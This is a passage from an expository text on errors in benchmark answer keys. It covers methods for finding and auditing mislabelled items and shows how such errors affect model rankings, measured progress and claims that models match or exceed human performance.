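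Models can still help improve an answer key. ReImageNet's team found GPT-4o useful for checking the work of trained annotators, who accepted its label about half the time when it disagreed with theirs. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models working together produce better labels than either alone. They acknowledge that the models' suggestions, though anonymous, may still influence annotators. They also warn that a benchmark labelled by the models under test could measure how closely a model resembles the one that labelled it.

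Suppose a model suggests labels for 1,000 items and is wrong on 100 of them. Reviewers correct 80 of the mistakes and accept the other 20. The model then scores 92 percent against the reviewed labels, although its true accuracy is 90 percent. Another model that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes will be right on about 18 of the 20 mislabelled items and be marked wrong on them, so it scores about 88.2 percent. The first model therefore gets an undeserved lead of almost 4 percentage points, even though reviewers corrected four fifths of its errors.

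*Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this advantage on a small scale. The alternative labels shown to the two judges came from three classifiers in the study. Under the judges' corrections to a sample of ImageNet-Hard, those three gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.7 for other top models. Hiding the alternatives only slightly reduced the share of labels the judges called wrong on a test set, from 38 to 35 percent. The effect seems modest here, but it is large enough to change the order of two close competitors.

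A builder can avoid the problem by taking suggestions only from models that will not appear on the leaderboard. Models from the same company tend to share mistakes, so the builder should also exclude models closely related to those on the leaderboard. If that isn't practical, people can label part of the test without any suggestions, and the builder can check whether the model that made the suggestions does worse on that part.

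### Finding the items worth checking

Wrong labels are usually a minority, so auditors often use a program to choose which items to check. *Confident learning*, a method developed by Northcutt and others, flags items whose label conflicts with a trained model's prediction. It therefore misses errors in the answer key that the model has learned.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions on which the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models is odd. They start from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. That makes sense if one underlying ability drives all the answers. Each question then follows a simpler version of the curve that Land and Bikel used, with ability θ and difficulty z:

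P(right) = σ(θ − z)

More able models are more likely to get each question right, so models that get one question right should also tend to do better on the others. A question that has a low or negative correlation with the rest of the test may be flawed.

Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) had a real flaw. One flawed question, in the safety test AIR-Bench, asked in slang for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds did better because they avoided the stereotype the question was testing for. In a Thai exam, a text-scanning program had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

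On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 bad questions that an earlier revision had missed. The two revisions used somewhat different criteria, because Truong and colleagues also counted faulty grading and the earlier team did not.

People need to review the flagged questions because a sound question can also be flagged. If it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't, strong models may do no better on it than weak ones. Like Land and Bikel's detector, the method needs a large and varied panel of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

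To save reviewers' time, the team also had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions first. When o1 judged a question invalid, it was right 98 percent of the time. But about 93 percent of the invalid questions had grading faults, and only about one question had a wrong reference answer, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model can find wrong reference answers.

Tests on artificial errors can also be misleading. Penquitt and colleagues tried three published methods for finding label errors in object detection, some of which had worked well on errors that researchers inserted on purpose. On the real errors in COCO, the three methods reached F1 scores between 19 and 31 percent. A simpler method reached 44 percent by taking every detection that matches nothing in the key and ranking them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it still found only half of the errors, and 62 percent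 of its flags were false alarms.

Stanford HAI reports that benchmark makers have had a mixed reaction to the *Fantastic Bugs* work. Most accept that measurements should be more reliable, but many are reluctant to commit to continual repairs.

### Auditing a random sample

Flagging helps to repair an answer key, but the flagged items can't show how many errors remain, because the program selected them for looking suspicious. To estimate that number, reviewers need a random sample of all the items, including those where the model and the key agree. They should judge each item without knowing which answer is the stored one and which came from a model, and preferably write down their own answer before seeing any options.

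Hidden items with known answers show how reliable reviewers are. Guo mixed 30 of these into the annotator's 450 images. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they judged, a miss rate of 29 percent. Correcting for these misses raises the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A from 10 percent to 14 percent (0.10 / 0.71).

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If three people each independently miss 29 percent of wrong labels, a majority vote still misses 20 percent. If they have the same misconception, for example about which animal is a polecat, voting may not help at all, and specialists are more useful than extra reviewers.

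Reviewers should also be free to say that they can't tell, as the HLE-Verified team did with its uncertain questions. Guo's annotator marked 60 of the 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear. Fourteen of the other 140 had a wrong label, which gives the 10 percent. If all the unclear labels were right, the share of wrong labels among the 200 images would be 7 percent, and if all were wrong, it would be 37 percent. Forcing the annotator to decide on every image would have hidden that range.

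The size of the sample depends on the precision that the auditor wants. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a way to keep it small. Their program works through these steps:

1. Group the items by their stored label, so that all the images labelled "pier" are together.
2. Use the reviews so far to predict the error rate in each group.
3. Choose a group for the next review, favouring large groups where the prediction is uncertain but giving every group a chance, and pick an item from it at random.
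4. Compare the reviewer's verdict with the prediction, and give the difference more weight if the item had a small chance of selection.
5. Stop when the interval around the estimated error rate is narrow enough.

The weighting in step 4 keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Bad predictions only make the audit longer.

Step 5 needs an interval that stays valid however often the auditor recalculates it. An ordinary 95 percent interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, so an auditor who recalculates it after every review and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled. Lin and colleagues use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. They also tried a cheaper method without that guarantee. In 100 simulated audits, its interval contained the true value at the moment of stopping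 in 96, but throughout the audit in only 71.

The table shows the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, at 95.5 percent confidence.

| Dataset | Full method | Same intervals, items chosen at random | An older confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife records from Kenya | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N (crowd-labelled images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
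| ReImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 |

For ImageNet, an auditor would have to review about 3 percent of the validation images. Selecting these images carefully saves only 9 percent of the work compared with choosing them at random, so a builder without special software loses little by drawing a simple random sample.

An error rate alone doesn't show how far a score is off, because that also depends on what the errors are. The Kenyan records are used to calculate a measure of biodiversity that can determine payments to landowners. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes may hardly matter. The submitted labels gave a diversity of 8.16, and the experts' labels gave 4.94. Lin and colleagues can therefore use the audit to estimate the final score instead of the error rate, as they did for F1 on ReImageNet.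 In a benchmark audit, that means recording whether the model's answer to each sampled item was right, and publishing the original, lenient and strict scores on the same items with their intervals.

The intervals account only for the error that comes from reviewing a random sample. Lin and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct, though they say that experts can be wrong. On ImageNet, their method would estimate the share of labels that ReImageNet's annotators reject to within 2 percentage points. But the share that ReaL rejects is 4.6 points higher, and reviewing more images under the same rules would not reduce that difference.

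## What survives of rankings, progress and human comparisons

ImageNet's two relabellings give different counts of wrong labels in the original, so nobody can say exactly how far off a model's old score is. But people mostly use benchmark scores to compare one model with another, this year's best model with last year's, or a model with a person, and these comparisons can be sound even when both scores are wrong.

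### How errors cancel

Wrong labels shift a model's score by e × (m − t), the share of wrong labels times how much more often the model matches them than gives the right answer. For two models, the error in the gap is the difference between their two shifts:

Measured gap − true gap = e × (m₁ − t₁) − e × (m₂ − t₂)

Suppose 6 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and two models each match 10 percent of the wrong labels and answer 70 percent of the affected questions correctly. Both scores are then 3.6 points too low, but the gap between them is accurate. If the first model instead matches 40 percent of the wrong labels and answers 40 percent of the affected questions correctly, its score is accurate, and it gains 3.6 points relative to the second model. This changes their order only if the second model's true score is higher by less than 3.6 points.

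Wrong labels can therefore distort a comparison less when the two models give similar answers, because only the questions they answer differently affect the gap between their scores. In this example, wrong labels can distort the gap by up to 12 points if the models differ on every mislabelled question, but by at most 1.2 points if they differ on only a tenth of them.

To compare two whole rankings, researchers often use *Kendall's tau*. It takes every possible pair of models and counts the pairs that are in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs that are in opposite orders (D). Without ties, the formula is:

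τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ) / 2.

In *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image generators, people corrected an AI judge's errors in a set of 50 pictures from five generators. Nano Banana 2 stayed in first place, but Seedream 5.0 Lite dropped from second to third. Nine of the ten pairs of models kept their order, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. With about ten pictures per model, this is only weak evidence about the full benchmark.

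### Where the order held and where it changed

In the best-known early study of this question, published in 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent in MNIST to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. Correcting ImageNet's labels left the order of 34 models essentially unchanged.

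On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels changed the order of the models. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 against the old labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Part of NASNet's fall may come from the method, because a ResNet-50 had flagged the suspect images and proposed the new labels, which favours models that give similar answers. That wouldn't explain why ResNet-18 also did better than ResNet-50.

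Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking. They randomly removed correctly labelled images to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones, then scored the models on the corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from about 3 to 9 percent. ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original labels, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the less accurate model.

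ImageNet's share of label errors may be higher than 3 percent, which would put it closer to that point. The team's experts also found errors among images that the program hadn't flagged, and including those would raise the share to between 5 and 6 percent. ReImageNet's annotators later put it at about 8 percent. But the crossing point was calculated from the flagged images, and ResNet-18 may not have the same advantage on the unflagged ones.

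Rankings were more stable in some later studies than in others. The order changed little after corrections to COCO and Humanity's Last Exam. On ImageNet-Hard, *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a rank correlation (tau) of 0.93 under strict scoring, so only about one pair of models in 30 changed order. But on the BIRD database questions, agents moved by up to nine places. On KITTI, a detector that had trailed by 49 points took the lead.

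How much a ranking changes when the labels change depends largely on how alike the models are and how close their scores were. On KITTI, some detectors had been trained on the benchmark's own labels and others had not, so changing the labels affected them very differently. On BIRD, about half of the sampled questions needed correction, so large shifts were possible among agents with similar scores.

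The word-sense test allows a closer look, because Philippov and colleagues graded the same saved answers from 11 systems against three sets of labels. Five of the systems are shown here:

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
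| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven systems, eight change order between the original labels and the newest ones. Seven of the eight pair a language model with a specialised system trained on older hand-labelled text. The eighth is GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which were 0.2 points apart under the original labels. The specialised systems keep their order among themselves.

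The top scorer among the three leading language models also changes with each set of labels. On the newest labels, the differences between the three are too small to be statistically reliable, so better labels haven't settled which is best.

Corrections can change whether a whole class of models appears to do better or worse than expected. *Hard or Mislabeled?* looks at 22 models that match pictures to text, and compares their accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with what their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original answers, but 2.1 points better with the corrected ones. Many of those corrections came from AI judges that had seen suggestions from a model of the same kind as the ones tested. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, the models still did worse than predicted, though the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

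### Agreement between two test sets

Two test sets may contain the same kinds of error, so similar rankings on both don't prove that a leaderboard is reliable. *SALUS* (2026), a study of automated audits for database questions, compares BIRD's public development set with its hidden test set. For the 30 systems that did best on the hidden set, the two rankings have a tau of 0.664, which means that about one in six pairs of systems is ordered differently.

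Some pairs of systems had scores too close to separate statistically on the development set. *SALUS* argues that if the hidden set had perfect labels, those pairs should keep the same order there only about half the time. They kept it far more often, which could mean that both sets reward the same annotation mistakes.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a system with a small, statistically insignificant lead is still somewhat more likely to be the better one, so its lead should reappear more than half the time even with perfect labels. The result is consistent with shared errors but doesn't prove them. It does mean that agreement with the hidden set isn't enough to show that BIRD's ranking is correct.

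### A lead smaller than the errors

New methods often beat the previous record by only a point or two, and errors in the answer key can change scores by more than that. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on self-driving vehicles. These vehicles often detect other traffic with lidar, a scanner that typically sweeps a laser round the scene ten times a second. A car on a motorway travels about three metres during one sweep. Annotators should draw its box where the car was at one fixed instant, but in three datasets they had often fitted the box to laser points from earlier or later in the sweep.

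The team wrote a program that estimates each vehicle's motion from several sweeps and moves its box to match. They ran it on ten sequences from each dataset and found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. Faster vehicles had larger errors.

Correcting a whole dataset would have taken too much computing time, so the team added errors to one instead. They treated the labels of Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, as correct and randomly shifted its boxes by amounts typical of the errors they had measured. The average precision of a detector called VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0. VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous record, set by a detector called FSD, by 2.3 points, about half the drop caused by the simulated errors.

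This doesn't show that FSD was the better detector. Nobody rescored FSD, which would presumably have lost points too, and the order could change only if the two detectors lost different amounts. The simulated errors may also be too large for the dataset as a whole, because the team based them on measurements from the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic.

The real errors, however, are systematic. In Argoverse 2, the boxes tend to sit ahead of the vehicles, and a detector trained on them can learn to place its own boxes there too. If one detector learns this offset better than another, the errors will not cancel. A lead of 2.3 points is therefore too small to establish which of the two detectors finds vehicles better.

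### Progress much larger than the errors

Progress is also measured as a difference between two scores, so any error they share cancels out. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8 percent in its makers' January 2025 paper. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That 66-point rise is much larger than the average gain of 7 to 10 points that the models tested by Zhai and colleagues got from correcting the exam.

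Faulty answers could explain the rise only if the newer model had learned to match them. About a quarter of the text-only questions had a problem statement or an answer that needed changing. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 matched the original answer on all of these and deserved none of the points, it would still score about 48 points on the rest of the exam, six times the best score of early 2025.

Three other things make the two scores hard to compare exactly:

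- The exam's failure screen pushed down the scores of the leading models of the time. Later models never went through it, so they would have scored somewhat higher even without being more capable.
- The 2026 score includes the use of tools, so it measures what a model can do with extra help.
- The questions have been public for almost two years, and a model may have seen some of the answers in training or in a search.

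These problems make the exact size of the improvement uncertain, and better labels wouldn't remove them because they aren't labelling errors. The corrected exam still shows large differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro led Grok 4.1 Fast by 20.5 points before the corrections and 19.2 after.

Further gains on the original exam will be harder to interpret. The models Zhai and colleagues tested matched the original answer key on 8 to 20 percent of the questions that needed changing. A model that did the same and answered every other question correctly would score about 76 to 79 percent, not far above the current best score. This range is approximate because it comes from the text-only questions and some of the other questions also have uncertain answers. If scores on the original exam rise well above that range, the most likely reason is that models are matching more of the faulty answers.

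### When a test is nearly used up

When the best models make few mistakes on a test, wrong reference answers can account for most of their apparent errors. GPT-5.5 appeared to miss 14.6 percent of the word-sense items with the original labels but only 4.4 percent with the newest ones, so human corrections to the labels removed about 70 percent of its apparent errors. The same corrections removed only 27 percent for the weaker GPT-4o mini, because most of its mistakes were real.

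Before language models took over, specialised systems had been stuck between about 79 and 83 percent on this test for years. Philippov and colleagues argue that the field treated the labels as the truth and kept looking for better models. The three sets of labels give very different accounts of what happened next:

| Gain over ConSeC (2021) | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
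| SANDWiCH (2025) | +4.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | +3.6 | +7.6 | +10.7 |

SANDWiCH was a bigger advance than GPT-5.5 when scored with the original labels. With the newest labels, its improvement over ConSeC almost disappears, while GPT-5.5's gain triples. The 2026 review may exaggerate this contrast because it looked only at labels that a panel built around GPT-5.5 had disputed. But the 2022 correction was made before GPT-5.5 existed, and scoring with those labels already cuts SANDWiCH's gain by more than half and doubles GPT-5.5's.

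So an old answer key can both create apparent progress and hide real progress on the same test. ImageNet's old labels also exaggerated the improvement from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student. Such exaggeration is most likely when the newer system learned from the same kind of labels as the test uses, as SANDWiCH and Noisy Student did.

Making the questions coarser doesn't restore the room for improvement. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related word senses, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 98.6 or 98.7 percent, so a new model could gain less than two points.

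### How a model can appear to match a person

Wrong labels cost an expert more points than they cost a weaker model, and the model may win some points back by repeating the key's mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels:

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 questions with correct labels | 864 | 834 |
| Right answers on the 100 questions with wrong labels | 96 | 60 |
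| Matches with the wrong label | 0 | 30 |
| True score | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Measured score | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The expert is 6.6 points better, but the benchmark shows a tie. With a few more matches, the model would look superhuman.

Correcting the labels could change how models compare with a human expert on the word-sense test. Philippov and colleagues cite an experiment by Meconi and colleagues (2025), in which an expert scored 91.25 percent on 400 random items and GPT-4o scored 82.5. GPT-5.5 later scored 91.8 percent on nearly the whole test with the same 2022 labels, about the same as the expert. Its score rose by another 3.8 points when lexicographers corrected those labels, but nobody has regraded the expert. With only 400 items, the expert's score also has a sampling error of almost three points either way.

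A model can be compared with several experts without a perfect answer key, by measuring how often it agrees with each expert and how often the experts agree with one another. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the disputed items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a top model reached the experts' level depended on how finely the key divided the meanings of a word. The model was significantly below the experts with WordNet's fine distinctions between senses, but statistically equivalent to them under three of four ways of merging related senses.

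### Weak human baselines

Even with a perfect answer key, comparing a model with people is misleading if the people did not do their best work. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, crowd workers spent an average of five seconds on each ImageNet picture, while experts spent 67 seconds and looked up unfamiliar classes. The experts more often concluded that neither of the two suggested labels was right, while the crowd workers tended to accept the alternative they were offered. A model could beat the crowd workers and still be well behind the experts.

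In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined claims that models outperform people at understanding language. Models had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. They objected that people had often answered only a small part of the test, that some reference answers were wrong, and that benchmark creators had given too little attention to annotators' pay and motivation. A human score of 90 percent on 100 questions could be about six points too high or too low, so a small sample alone can leave such a claim unsupported.

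A well-known claim of human parity came from machine translation. In 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that raters who judged sentences one at a time found no significant difference in quality between the system's output and professional translations.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Their raters preferred the human translation more strongly when reading whole documents than when reading isolated sentences. A translated sentence can be fine by itself but name an organisation differently from the sentence before, and a rater who sees only that sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

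In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) reported further problems with the claim of human parity. Some of the Chinese source text had been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine output better than non-experts did, and the human translations in the test had faults of their own. The announced result relied on easier text, less skilled raters and a weak human baseline, all of which made the machine look better.

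Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and some recent comparisons favour it. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compares the official human translation of documents from 33 companies with four other translations. Professional evaluators counted errors of accuracy, language and style, and the official translation came last, mainly because of its style.

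That is good evidence that a published human translation is not always the best available standard. It is weaker evidence that models translate better than people, because some of the models were told what the translation was for, and the official translators may have followed different instructions. The evaluators also sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation but not in another.

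*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) separates accuracy from fluency, which a single score combines. It found that machine translations were more accurate than the human reference but clearly less fluent. A company translating a manual might reasonably prefer the machine's version, while a publisher translating a novel might prefer the human one.
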